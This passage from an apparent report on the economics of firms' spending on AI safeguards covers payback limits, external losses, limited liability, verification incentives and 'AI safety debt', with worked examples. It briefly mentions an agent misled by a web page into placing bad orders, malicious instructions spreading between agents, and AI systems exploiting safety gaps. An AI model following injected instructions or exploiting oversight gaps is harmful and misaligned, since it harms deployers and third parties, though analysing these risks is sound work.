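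Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, make a related argument that better tools reduce the amount worth spending. They extend Gordon and Loeb's model of security investment to several periods and add a term, d, that equals 1 when a firm adopts a disruptive technology and 0 otherwise. Their example of such a technology is software that detects unusual behaviour on a network, where older tools look for known attack code. The probability that an attack succeeds becomes:

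S(z, v) = v / (1 + αz)^(β + d)

The new technology makes a given level of protection cheaper. In the earlier example, halving an expected loss of $400,000 cost $100,000. With d equal to 1, it costs about $41,000. Percia David and colleagues also conclude that the best level of spending falls, but this doesn't follow from their formula. At the $400,000 expected loss, the firm should still spend $100,000, and its remaining loss drops from $200,000 to $100,000. The best level of spending falls from about $216,000 to $171,000 when the expected loss is $1 million, but rises from about $41,000 to $59,000 when the expected loss is $200,000.

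Under the formula, a firm also has no reason to hold back spending before the new tool arrives, because each period's spending protects only that period. A firm has reason to wait only when safeguards last long enough for a new model or tool to make them obsolete, as in the $300,000 example. Percia David and colleagues did not simulate their model or test it on data.

### Payback limits as a rough allowance for waiting

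Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to postpone a decision. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to see how things turn out first, and should count that loss as a cost. McDonald and Siegel showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under ordinary assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are worth twice what it costs. The usual rule of accepting any project with a positive net present value leads firms to invest too early.

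Few managers calculate option values. But a strict hurdle rate or payback limit also delays investment, and McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, asked whether such rules might do nearly as well as the full calculation. In the model, a project costs I and its value V drifts up and down at random. If the firm invests once the value reaches some trigger A, the opportunity is worth:

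W = (A − I) × (V / A)^b

The firm should invest once the project's value reaches I × b/(b − 1), where I is the project's cost and b is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the project's value becomes more volatile. With a 12% discount rate, an 8% risk-free interest rate and no expected growth in the project's value, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.63 times its cost if volatility is 30% a year, and twice its cost if volatility is 40%.

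A payback limit also sets a trigger. With no expected growth and a 12% discount rate, a project that just meets a limit of T years is worth 1/(0.12 × T) times its cost. The table uses McDonald's formula to show how much of the option value different limits would preserve for a project worth exactly its cost today.

| Payback limit | Equivalent hurdle rate | Kept at 30% volatility | Kept at 40% volatility | Kept at 80% volatility |
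|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 100% | 96% | 70% |
| 3 years | 33% | 71% | 92% | 96% |
| 2 years | 50% | 45% | 73% | 100% |
| 15 months | 80% | 24% | 51% | 96% |

McDonald considered volatilities of 20% to 40% and found that a 20% hurdle rate generally captures at least half of the option value, and often 90%. At those volatilities, option value is a good defence of a five-year limit and a fair defence of a three-year one. It doesn't justify the 15-month limit that Anderson and Newell inferred for most audited factories, which would lose between half and three-quarters of the value. A 15-month limit is close to ideal only if the volatility of a project's value is about 80% a year.

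Some evidence suggests that firms consider the value of waiting when they set hurdle rates. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, by Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, compared firms' hurdle rates with their characteristics. The standard model of the cost of capital explained 10% of the variation between firms, while measures of how much a firm would gain by waiting for better opportunities explained 35%. Fast-growing firms set higher hurdle rates even though their capital was cheaper. These are correlations, but they're hard to reconcile with the idea that high hurdle rates are simply a mistake.

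The benefits of AI safeguards may well be volatile enough for a short payback limit to make sense, since AI models and threats change so quickly, but nobody has measured that volatility. The model also applies only to uncertainty that a firm can resolve by watching. A deployer that waits six months will learn whether a new AI model has come out, but almost nothing about whether its yearly risk of a serious failure is 8% or 5%, because it has about a 96% chance of seeing no failure in the first case and 97% in the second.

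Delaying a safety project also has different consequences from delaying the investment in the basic model, where the firm loses some earnings but can always invest later. McDonald also tried a version in which the opportunity may suddenly disappear, for example because a rival takes it. The firm should then wait less, and a manager who overlooks that risk can lose a lot of value. Similarly, a firm that delays a safety project until after a serious accident can no longer prevent that accident, and also has to pay for it.

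In *How Bad Can Short Termism Be?*, Dobbs tested a stricter combination of a three-year payback limit and a 25% hurdle rate at a firm with a 10% cost of capital. The rules cost the firm little on projects with 40% volatility unless earnings were shrinking very fast. On stable projects with 5% volatility and shrinking earnings, they destroyed nearly all the value, because a project that fails the test today and declines steadily will never pass it. Safeguards that lose value every year can easily fall into this group. A short limit is therefore most harmful for routine protection against common, well-understood errors, because a firm can predict the benefits of that protection fairly well.

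### Projected savings that don't appear

Firms may also be right to distrust the figures in a safety proposal. Anderson and Newell had only energy auditors' forecasts of savings to suggest that American factories were turning down very profitable projects, and they had no comparison group of factories without audits. *Is There An Energy-Efficiency Gap?* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment with a comparison group. Ryan recruited more than 400 textile and chemical plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and offered a random half of them a free energy audit.

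The auditors recommended mostly small projects, with a median cost of $361 and a median projected return of 104% a year, or a payback period of just under one year. If the plants had trusted these forecasts and accepted every project with a projected return of at least 105%, they would have invested $6,981 each. They actually invested only $368 more than the plants that were not offered an audit, and that difference could be due to chance.

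Ryan's explanation is that each project has fixed costs that the auditors left out. A manager's time, for instance, could easily cost more than a $361 project saves. A few plants did invest heavily, about $72,000, which fits the idea that plants make improvements when they are replacing equipment anyway. However, Ryan inferred these costs from the pattern of investment and didn't measure them directly.

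The projected energy savings didn't appear either. *Energy Productivity and Energy Demand* (Ryan 2018) reports that auditors had projected a 10% fall in energy use, but after two years the plants offered audits were using 9.5% more electricity than the others. The standard error was 7.3 points, so the true change may have been zero, but Ryan could rule out the projected fall. The plants had become somewhat more efficient in their use of equipment, and they responded by running it about an hour longer each day. Ryan estimates that they still gained, through extra production instead of lower bills.

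AI safeguards could have a similar effect. If a firm's agent makes fewer expensive mistakes, the firm may let it handle larger payments, and total losses may then stay about the same. The firm would be better off, but a finance chief who doubted a proposal's forecast of a $300,000 fall in losses would have been right.

This argument is strongest for small safeguards. A few hours of management time can wipe out the gain from a $361 project, but it makes little difference to a monitoring system worth $358,000 more than it costs. For large safeguards, a sceptical finance chief needs evidence that the projected reduction in risk is too high. Ryan's experiment is a reason to check such projections, but it doesn't show how far off they are for AI.

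### What incidents cost the firm

The most direct defence of low spending is that incidents often cost little. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, analysed about 12,000 cyber incidents. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost the company about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. eWEEK's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* cites Romanosky's comparison figures of 1.3% for retail shrinkage (stock lost to theft, damage and error) and 0.9% for online fraud. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

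This conclusion is weak because a firm should base its budget on the average loss, which can be far higher than the typical loss. If nine incidents cost $200,000 each and a tenth costs $20 million, the average loss is $2.18 million.

Romanosky's figure is also out of date. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) found that the median loss from a security incident had risen from $190,000 to almost $3 million since 2008, and that an organisation's yearly chance of an incident had nearly quadrupled. The study relies on public records, which probably capture large losses more often than small ones, so $3 million may be too high for an ordinary incident, but it is hard to attribute a 15-fold rise to that bias alone. The yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenue below $1 billion but halved for those above $100 billion. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights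 Study* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that ransomware has become much more expensive, while the largest system intrusions now cost far less.

There is less evidence about AI. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports a 2025 IBM estimate that staff use of unapproved AI tools added about $200,000 to the average cost of a data breach. The sum is modest, but it covers leaks through tools the firm never chose to deploy, so it is weak evidence about approved agents that can move money or change records.

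For large public companies, the cost of a cyberattack depends heavily on what the attackers take. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) studied attacks disclosed between 2005 and 2014 and measured how share prices moved, relative to expected movements, in the three days around each announcement. When attackers took financial information or social security numbers, the company lost 1.12% of its market value on average, or about $607 million for a company of average size in the sample. That is some 3,000 times RAND's typical cost. These companies also had slower sales growth for three years and lower credit ratings.

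Kamiya and colleagues found some evidence that firms learn from attacks. Afterwards, boards were more likely to oversee risk, and they cut the chief executive's bonus as a share of pay. But a second attack within a year hurt the share price much more than a first one did. The fall was also about six percentage points worse at firms whose boards had shown no sign of attention to risk before the attack. Firms whose boards watch risk may be better run in other ways too, so their precautions may not explain the whole difference. The results still suggest that a large company can lose a lot of money if it waits for an attack before it prepares.

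When attackers took other personal information, such as medical records, driving licence details or emails, share prices hardly moved. A company that holds only this kind of data could reasonably conclude that its shareholders have little to gain from more protection, even if its patients or customers might want it very much.

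## The view that firms underspend because others bear the losses

On this view, safety spending is low mainly because much of the loss falls on customers, other firms or people who never dealt with the deployer. A deployer can look decades ahead and estimate every risk correctly but still spend too little by society's standard, because it counts only the losses it expects to bear. The deployer that refused the $400,000 monitoring system did so because most of the savings would have gone to others, so a longer payback limit would not have changed its decision.

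### Who else loses when an agent fails

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a purchasing agent that places forty bad orders before anyone checks them. The manufacturer loses cash, but a rival loses revenue too, and workers face more danger if the supplies affect safety. Neither the rival nor the workers agreed to let an agent place the orders.

Victims would also struggle to show who was at fault. The seller's web page misled the agent, the retrieval software failed to filter the page out, the model followed it, and the deployer gave the agent authority to order and reviewed its work too rarely. If a victim can't trace the harm to one firm, no firm has to count it as a cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Delay weakens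 the incentive in two ways: an impatient firm gives little weight to a distant loss, and a patient firm may expect that nobody will connect the loss to it by then.

People also take less care with other people's safety than with their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that someone who might be hurt in an accident has a reason to be careful even when insurance covers the bill, because money doesn't fully make up for an injury. A deployer whose system can only injure strangers doesn't have that reason.

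Customers are a less clear case. If they can see that a deployer's system is risky, they can leave or demand a lower price, so the losses they expect reduce the deployer's own revenue. This works only if customers can judge the risk and have another supplier to turn to. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues found that share prices hardly moved when attackers took medical records or emails, which suggests that investors expected few patients or users to leave. Their study didn't measure what those people lost, so it doesn't show how large the external loss was.

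### Losses larger than the firm

Even if the law held deployers liable for all the harm they cause, a firm could not lose more than it owns. Its shareholders could lose their investment, but limited liability would protect the rest of their wealth.

Suppose a deployer worth $5 million runs a system with a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, but the firm's share is $50,000, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $5 million. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs $200,000 a year, society gains a net $300,000 a year, but the firm loses a net $150,000.

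Limited liability also affects which safeguards the firm prefers. Better containment might reduce the possible harm from $50 million to $10 million, which would cut the total expected loss by $400,000 a year. The firm would gain nothing from this, since it would lose its $5 million in either case. Halving the chance of an accident would save it $25,000 a year. The firm therefore has some reason to pay for tests and monitoring that make accidents less likely, but none to pay for access limits that would still leave a loss larger than its assets.

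The incentive to underspend matters most for small deployers and thinly funded subsidiaries. A large bank, by contrast, could pay for most of the harm its customer-service agent might do. Managers may also be more careful than the shareholders' stake would suggest, because a bankruptcy would cost them their jobs.

### When a firm's care depends on its neighbours

Some firms underspend because their partners do. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, studied losses that can happen only once, such as a plane crash or a bankruptcy, and that may start at another firm. Their main example is an airline that can screen the bags it loads itself but also carries bags transferred from other airlines. However carefully it screens its own bags, a bomb can still arrive in a bag from a careless partner.

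The same reasoning can apply to two deployers whose agents exchange data and instructions. Suppose a failure would cost each firm $1 million. Without a safeguard, each firm has a 20% chance per year of a failure that starts in its own system, and a 15% chance of a failure that spreads to its partner. The safeguard costs $180,000 a year and prevents failures that start in the firm's own system, but not those that spread from its partner. With these invented numbers, Heal and Kunreuther's formulas give the following yearly costs to one firm, including expected losses.

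| | Partner has the safeguard | Partner has no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the safeguard | $180,000 | $330,000 |
| Firm does not buy it | $200,000 | $320,000 |

If the partner is careful, the safeguard saves the firm $200,000 and is worth buying. If the partner is careless, it saves only $170,000, because in 15% of cases the failure would have reached the firm through the partner anyway. Both firms would be better off if both bought the safeguard, but if neither has it, neither gains by being the first to buy it.

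The problem gets worse as the network grows. With ten careless partners, the same safeguard is worth only about $39,000 a year. Heal and Kunreuther show that in a large computer network, the value of protecting one's own machine falls towards zero when nobody else is protected, because a virus can damage one machine after another. For airlines it falls only to about 63% of its full value, because a bomb can explode only once. AI failures could be of either kind. A malicious instruction that agents pass to each other would spread like a virus, while a mistaken payment harms only a few parties.

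Heal and Kunreuther's result depends on the assumption that a firm's safeguard can't stop failures that come from other firms. A deployer can often check what it receives from other firms' agents, and these checks become more valuable when those firms are careless. The argument therefore explains low spending on preventing a firm's own faults better than low spending on defences against the faults of others.

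Persuading one firm may be enough to change everyone's decision. In Heal and Kunreuther's example of three airlines, screening costs two of them 85 units per trip, and a bomb would cost 1,000. When nobody screens, screening is worth 71.25 to each of these two, so neither starts. The third airline is five times as likely as the others to pass a bomb to another airline. If it starts screening, screening becomes worth 90 to each of the other two, and both follow. If many deployers rely on one agent platform, the company running it may be in the third airline's position.

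Deliberate attackers complicate this because they look for weak targets. When other firms improve their defences, a firm that hasn't done so becomes more likely to be attacked and has more reason to invest. But some of its spending then only diverts attacks to other firms, so total losses may fall by less than its own losses do.

Heal and Kunreuther apply the same model inside a single company. One trader in Singapore destroyed the British bank Barings, and a division that knows others are taking such risks has less reason to control its own. Product teams that pay for their own AI oversight therefore have another reason to spend too little, even when no one outside the company would lose anything.

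### How far spending falls short

*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) adds external losses to the Gordon–Loeb model of security investment. In the original model, a firm should spend at most 37% of its own expected loss. A firm acting for society would apply that ceiling to the total expected loss, including losses borne by others. Krutilla and colleagues report that this social ceiling exceeds the firm's own expected loss once external losses pass about 172% of the firm's own.

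The figure follows from the exact ceiling, 1/e, where e is about 2.718. If external losses are x times the firm's own loss, the social ceiling is (1 + x)/e times the firm's own loss. The social ceiling therefore exceeds the firm's own loss when x is greater than e − 1, or about 1.72.

Suppose a deployer expects to lose $1 million a year from failures that cost other people another $2 million. Its private ceiling on safety spending is about $368,000, and the social ceiling is about $1.104 million. Spending more than $1 million could therefore be worthwhile for society, though a finance chief would find it absurd to spend that much to avoid losing $1 million.

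The best amount to spend on safety is usually well below the ceiling. In the simpler version of the model, where the first $100,000 of spending halves the loss, the deployer would spend about $216,000, while the best amount for society is about $448,000. The additional $232,000 would prevent $401,000 of losses, but the deployer would bear only $134,000 of those losses. External losses triple the total loss here but only about double the best budget, because each extra dollar prevents less than the one before.

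Some evidence suggests that external losses from data breaches are this large. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate external losses and how far courts make firms pay for them. According to Krutilla and colleagues, Farrow and Szanton thought that real losses could well exceed the 172% threshold, as did Gordon's group. The US Council of Economic Advisers (2018), in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, warned that external losses may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. But legal cases are an unrepresentative sample, since many victims never learn who harmed them and never sue. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI agents.

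A deployer also decides how widely to use AI, and external losses affect this choice as well. In Choi's model, if q is deployment and d is security spending, the firm's profit is:

profit = (θ + μ)q − q²/2 − [q/(q + d)] × λθq − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm has prepared its work for AI, and λ is the severity of losses. The term q/(q + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The best choices are d = q(√(λθ) − 1) and q = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), provided both are positive.

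Suppose θ, μ and the true value of λ are all 4. Society then does best if the firm deploys 1 unit of AI and spends 3 on security. A firm that bears only a quarter of the losses acts as though λ were 1, so it deploys 5 units and spends 5 on security. That is more than the social optimum in total, but only a third as much per unit of AI. The chance of a breach is 50% instead of 25%, and the total expected loss is ten times as high. With these invented values, the firm's main mistake is deploying too much AI, and a regulator who looked only at the size of the security budget would miss it.

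### Checking agents' work when others pay for mistakes

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to firms that deploy AI agents. They argue that agents' work is becoming very cheap, but that checking it, which they call "verification", remains expensive because it depends on scarce human experts. Verification includes much of the monitoring and human review that deployers buy.

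In the model, each of many deployers chooses an amount of verification effort v, and each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. Total effort, V, raises the share s of agents' output that people can reliably check. Harm comes from output that is both unchecked and contrary to what people intended. If L is the amount of agent work and τ is the degree to which agents follow human intent, from 0 to 1, the harm is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L.

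A deployer bears only a fraction ϑ of this harm. It increases its effort until the cost of one more unit equals the harm that the unit would save the deployer:

marginal cost of effort = ϑ × (1 − τ) × L × (increase in s from more effort)

A planner who cared about everyone would set ϑ to 1. Since the marginal cost rises with effort, any deployer with ϑ below 1 does too little checking, and one with ϑ close to zero does almost none. In the simplest case, where marginal cost is proportional to effort and each unit of effort changes s by the same amount, a deployer that bears 40% of the harm does 40% of the checking that the planner would choose.

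Making a deployer liable for its own accidents might not raise its ϑ all the way to 1. Catalini and colleagues argue that one firm's checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use. A deployer that paid for every accident its agents caused would still have no reason to count this benefit to other firms.

They also describe a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell carefully checked work from unchecked work. A careful deployer then has higher costs but can't charge more, so cheaper rivals drive it out of the market. This weakens the argument that customers will punish unsafe firms, at least where mistakes take years to appear.

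In a second version of the model, the deployer sets its verification budget to minimise its total spending on verification and on harm it must pay for. The budget it chooses rises with liability and with the number of agents, and falls as agents become more reliable. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the firm, and to do without them where harms are diffuse and enforcement is weak.

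This prediction is useful, but the paper doesn't test it. The central result follows almost immediately from the assumption that deployers bear only part of the harm. The model shows the direction, but the size of the error depends on ϑ, which nobody has measured.

### When competition raises safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, seems to conclude the opposite, that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than is best for their industry's profits. In the paper's model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Only the deployers bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or penalties. The model covers fairly minor errors that more safety training makes rarer, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes.

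The game has four stages and the firms play it once:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to sell.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the sales decisions. Each deployer turns out to have a target level of safety training:

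target = (βbA/c)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b is the accident cost that more training could remove, β is how quickly training removes it, c is the price of training data, and A is how much the deployer's profit rises when its costs fall. The deployer adds only the training still needed to reach the target after the developer has done its share. If the developer trains more, the deployer adds less, but total training never falls.

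A deployer that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer between firms. Competition therefore gives each deployer more reason to invest in reducing accident costs than the industry as a whole has. More competition does not always make AI safer, however, because it also reduces profits and can lower the total amount of training.

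Tsoy compares the deployers' choice with two benchmarks, industry profit and "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the benefit consumers get from the products. Neither includes the harm accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds this harm, and its formulas can show how much the omission matters. The table assumes that β equals 1 and that there are five deployers, which sell fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and do at least some of the training themselves.

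| What the benchmark counts | Best level of safety, if deployers choose 100 |
|---|---|
| Industry profit | 52 |
| Industry profit and consumers' benefit from the products | 92 |
| The same, minus accident harm to consumers of twice the deployers' own avoidable cost | 150 |

The deployers invest too much by the first two standards but reach only two-thirds of the best level by the third. With these numbers, they switch from overinvesting to underinvesting once the harm to consumers exceeds about 22% of their own avoidable accident costs. This calculation assumes that enough training would remove all harm to consumers. If some harm would remain, the best level would be lower, because safer products would be cheaper, which could increase sales and therefore accidents.

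Tsoy's result therefore doesn't refute Catalini and colleagues. Deployers compete on safety when they pay for their own accidents but neglect it when other people pay. The game also has no time horizon, so it can't show the effect of a strict payback limit. Its only safety measure is extra training, whereas many deployers rent a model and spend their safety budget on tests, monitoring and reviewers.

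The developer may invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry as a whole. Its training makes every deployer's product safer, but it bargains with each deployer separately and gets only part of the value it creates. The deployers would together be willing to pay for a safer model, but they have no way to do so jointly. Tsoy briefly extends the analysis to free models that firms can download and finds that total safety is generally lower, because each deployer has to do all the extra training alone.

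Tsoy also uses the model to examine several kinds of regulation, assuming perfect enforcement:

- A minimum safety level for deployed products has no effect if it is below what deployers would choose anyway. A higher minimum raises total safety and never reduces the developer's investment, but a very strict one could make deployers give up on AI.
- A minimum for the developer's model never reduces total safety either, although deployers may respond by doing less themselves. If it is too strict, the developer may leave the market.
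- Higher fines for accidents lead to more investment and lower profits.
- Subsidies can raise both investment and profits, at a cost to the public.

In this model, if the regulator moves some of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, only the fee changes, because the developer charges deployers more to cover it. Only the total liability affects safety. This result probably wouldn't hold if either of them could go bankrupt, or if victims could sue one more easily than the other.

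### Telling impatience from external loss

An outsider who sees a low safety budget usually can't tell whether the firm is impatient or expects others to bear the losses. In Krutilla and colleagues' formula, the best stock of protection depends on the yearly loss divided by r + δ, where r is the firm's required return and δ is the depreciation rate. Reducing the loss the firm counts therefore has the same effect as raising its required return.

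With depreciation of 30%, a firm that bears every loss but requires an 80% return divides the loss by 1.10. A patient firm that requires a 10% return divides it by 0.40. The two firms hold the same amount of protection if the patient firm bears about 36% of the losses (0.40/1.10). This is a calculation from the published formula, not a finding about real firms. It holds for any size of loss and any effectiveness of spending.

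The two firms have different safeguards. The next table uses the earlier example, in which an unprotected deployer's failures cost $1 million a year in total.

| Depreciation rate | Requires 10%, bears all losses | Requires 80%, bears all losses | Requires 10%, bears 36% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $607,100 | $233,300 | $326,400 |
| 30% | $400,000 | $201,500 | $201,500 |
| 100% | $201,500 | $135,700 | $81,800 |

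The patient firm that bears 36% of the losses holds more durable safeguards, such as access controls, than the impatient firm, but fewer safeguards that it has to renew every year. It should also spend less on human review, because it escapes most of the loss and so has less reason to pay reviewers, while a payback limit hardly affects that spending. To use this test, a researcher would need to know how a firm divides its safety spending, not just the total.

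Comparing failures that hurt the firm with failures that hurt other people would also help separate the two explanations. A patient firm that doesn't bear all its losses will protect its own bank account well and its customers' data less well, while an impatient firm that does bear them all will neglect both if the protection takes years to pay off.

Many deployers may both require high returns and bear only part of the losses. At 30% depreciation, a firm that requires an 80% return and bears 36% of the losses would hold about $81,800 of protection, when $400,000 would be best for society. Either making the firm fully liable or persuading it to accept a 10% return would raise its protection to $201,500, about half of the best level.

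## The view that skipped safety work is a hidden debt, and how soon it comes due

On the hidden-debt view, many deployers lack even a rough idea of what a safeguard would save, unlike those that demand quick returns or leave others to bear their losses. A team that skips a test or postpones an access limit saves its firm money now, but somebody will later have to close the gap, usually at a higher price, or pay for the failure it allows. The saving appears in this quarter's accounts, but the later cost isn't in the accounts, the budget or the investment proposal, so the firm would miss it however long a payback period it allowed.

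Researchers can test part of this view, because software engineers have studied shortcuts for decades and AI coding tools now let programmers produce work much faster than anyone can check it. The timing of the cost matters because a payback limit makes a firm ignore costs that arrive late, so it can't explain why a firm ignores costs that arrive within a few months.

### From technical debt to AI safety debt

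In 1992 Ward Cunningham, an American programmer, compared releasing imperfect code to taking out a loan. The team gets its product out sooner and learns from seeing people use it. It repays the loan by rewriting the code, and until then the interest is the extra time that every change to muddled code takes. Technical debt is the later work that such a shortcut creates. Cunningham thought a little of it was good if the team repaid it promptly. The sceptics make a similar case for launching with a few safeguards and adding others later, and both arguments assume that the team remembers what work it has put off.

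Debt is harder to keep track of with machine learning. In 2015 Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others of their own. One is that other teams may rely on a model without its owners knowing. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing team that quietly reuses a model built for sorting customer-support messages. When the owners update the model, the marketing team's reports go wrong without warning. Nobody had a reason to record this debt, because nobody had decided to take it on.

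Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found 31 kinds of AI technical debt, which they sorted by cause into seven classes: data and libraries, code, algorithms, architecture, operations, documentation, and testing. They connected these debts to six safety hazards and twelve security weaknesses. Of the 34 remedies they collected, 26 concern security and only eight safety, so the review offers deployers less help with accidents than with attacks. It shows which problems researchers write about, but not how often firms have them or what they cost. Its most useful observation for deployers is that these debts often go unnoticed until a system performs badly or fails.

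*We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) extends the debt metaphor to safety. AI safety debt is the cost of closing the gaps between the safeguards a system has and those it needs. For a deployer, the needed safeguards include at least those that its own safety claims require. The principal is the cost of closing the gaps today, and the interest is what delay adds to that cost. The debt also creates exposure, which is the harm that could happen while the gaps stay open.

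Wallich and Douglas propose a register of such debts, with a structured "debt card" for each. A deployer's entry might look like this (the case and its figures are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | A person approves every supplier payment above $10,000 |
| Gap | The agent can split a large payment into small ones, and no check adds them up |
| Principal | $40,000 to build and test the missing check |
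| Interest | $3,000 for each month of delay, because teams keep building new processes around the current rule |
| Exposure | A 1% chance each month of losing $500,000, or an expected $5,000 a month |

Closing this gap costs $40,000 today or $76,000 in a year, and waiting the year adds an expected loss of $60,000. If the firm will have to build the check eventually, building it now saves $8,000 a month and pays back in five months. If someone had written the entry, a finance chief with a one-year payback limit would approve the work.

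The entry can also justify not fixing the gap. Unlike a mortgage, a safety debt largely disappears when the firm stops using the system. If the firm plans to retire the agent in six months, it will never have to pay the principal, and its expected loss over that time is only $30,000. In that case, it should leave the gap open or limit how much the agent can pay out.

Wallich and Douglas write mainly about the most advanced AI systems, and they list four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. The systems' capabilities and uses change unpredictably. Closing a safety gap may require science that hasn't been done yet, in which case nobody knows how much it would cost. Most of the harm falls on third parties. And attackers, or AI systems themselves, may exploit a gap, which doesn't happen with code that is merely hard to read.

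Unsolved scientific problems should hinder deployers less than they hinder developers, since logs, access limits and undo functions rely on known methods. But the entry above doesn't allow for unpredictable change. A new version of the model could raise the monthly risk from 1% to 5% overnight, and the register would be wrong until someone revised it.

### Why prevention earns no credit

Managers often have little reason to look for such gaps. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why most companies gain so little from proven methods such as lean production and total quality management. They concluded that companies kept setting improvement work aside under pressure for output, and that the methods were seldom at fault.

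In Repenning and Sterman's account, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning the state of its equipment, processes and skills. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining it. A team that falls behind can work longer hours or spend less time on maintenance. Cutting maintenance raises output immediately, because capability takes a while to decline. Once capability declines, output drops, and the team falls further behind and cuts maintenance again. They call this the capability trap.

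Suppose the team that runs a deployer's AI systems spends a fifth of its time on tests, logs and documentation, and the rest on new features. It then stops this maintenance, and its capability falls by 2% a week, a rate invented for this example. Output rises by 25% in the first week and stays above its old level for twelve weeks. After 24 weeks, the team has produced almost exactly as much in total as it would have with maintenance, but its weekly output is about 23% below the old level and still falling. If the team resumes maintenance, its remaining output at first drops by another fifth, which can make the fix look like a further failure.

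A manager who judges the decision after one quarter sees almost nothing but good weeks and concludes that the maintenance was a waste of time. Even a manager with a one-year payback limit can make this mistake. The shortcut starts to lose money within six months, but by then the loss no longer looks like a result of the shortcut. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers tend to blame falling performance on their staff and respond with more pressure. People also get noticed for rescuing a failing system but not for keeping one from failing. According to MIT Sloan's coverage of Repenning's 2025 book with Donald Kieffer, it is especially hard to win support for prevention in high-risk industries, where feedback comes late.

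The theory is based on case studies of companies that had nothing to do with AI. It explains how a firm can end up constantly fixing problems, but not how many firms do. To find out how soon skipped checks harm a firm, we need data on work that people produced faster than they could check it.

### How soon unchecked code slows a project down

The most detailed data concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't. Most of the projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, judging by the date of their first Cursor settings file. The study compared how the two groups changed from month to month, so that trends affecting all projects would cancel out.

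In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months, but the flaws remained. SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, gave 30% more warnings on average after adoption. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 41%.

The study's estimates don't support the conclusion that the debt wiped out the whole gain in output within two months. They imply that a 41% rise in complexity reduces the next month's new code by about 22%, which is far too little to cancel such a large gain. He, Miller and colleagues calculate that cancelling it would take a roughly threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. They think it very plausible that many developers tried Cursor, grew frustrated and stopped using it. Output did stay higher in months when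 developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The study does show that the debt starts to reduce the amount of new code within about a month.

Most of the debt apparently came from writing much more code, since the new code wasn't much worse line for line. After allowing for the size of each project's code, He, Miller and colleagues found that Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and increased complexity by only about 9%. A deployer whose agents process twice as many claims with the same error rate would have twice as many errors to find.

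More recent data on autonomous agents make the timing less clear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects with at least ten pull requests from agents (proposed code changes that other people can review before they are added to the project). After agents were introduced, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%.

The change in output depended on whether projects had used AI tools before. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, new lines of code more than tripled in the first month and were still at least 49% above the expected level half a year later. In 117 projects that had already used AI editors, output rose only briefly, and by the sixth month they were adding 61% fewer lines than expected. Agarwal and colleagues had only 73 comparison projects for this second group. The group's code was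 also growing more complex two months before the agents arrived, so the agents can't have caused all of the change.

The 401 projects count against the view that the debt always comes due quickly. Their complexity was up by about 49% after five months, yet their output was still well above normal. The agents may have sped up the work enough to offset any slowdown from the added complexity, or the larger effects may take more than six months to appear.

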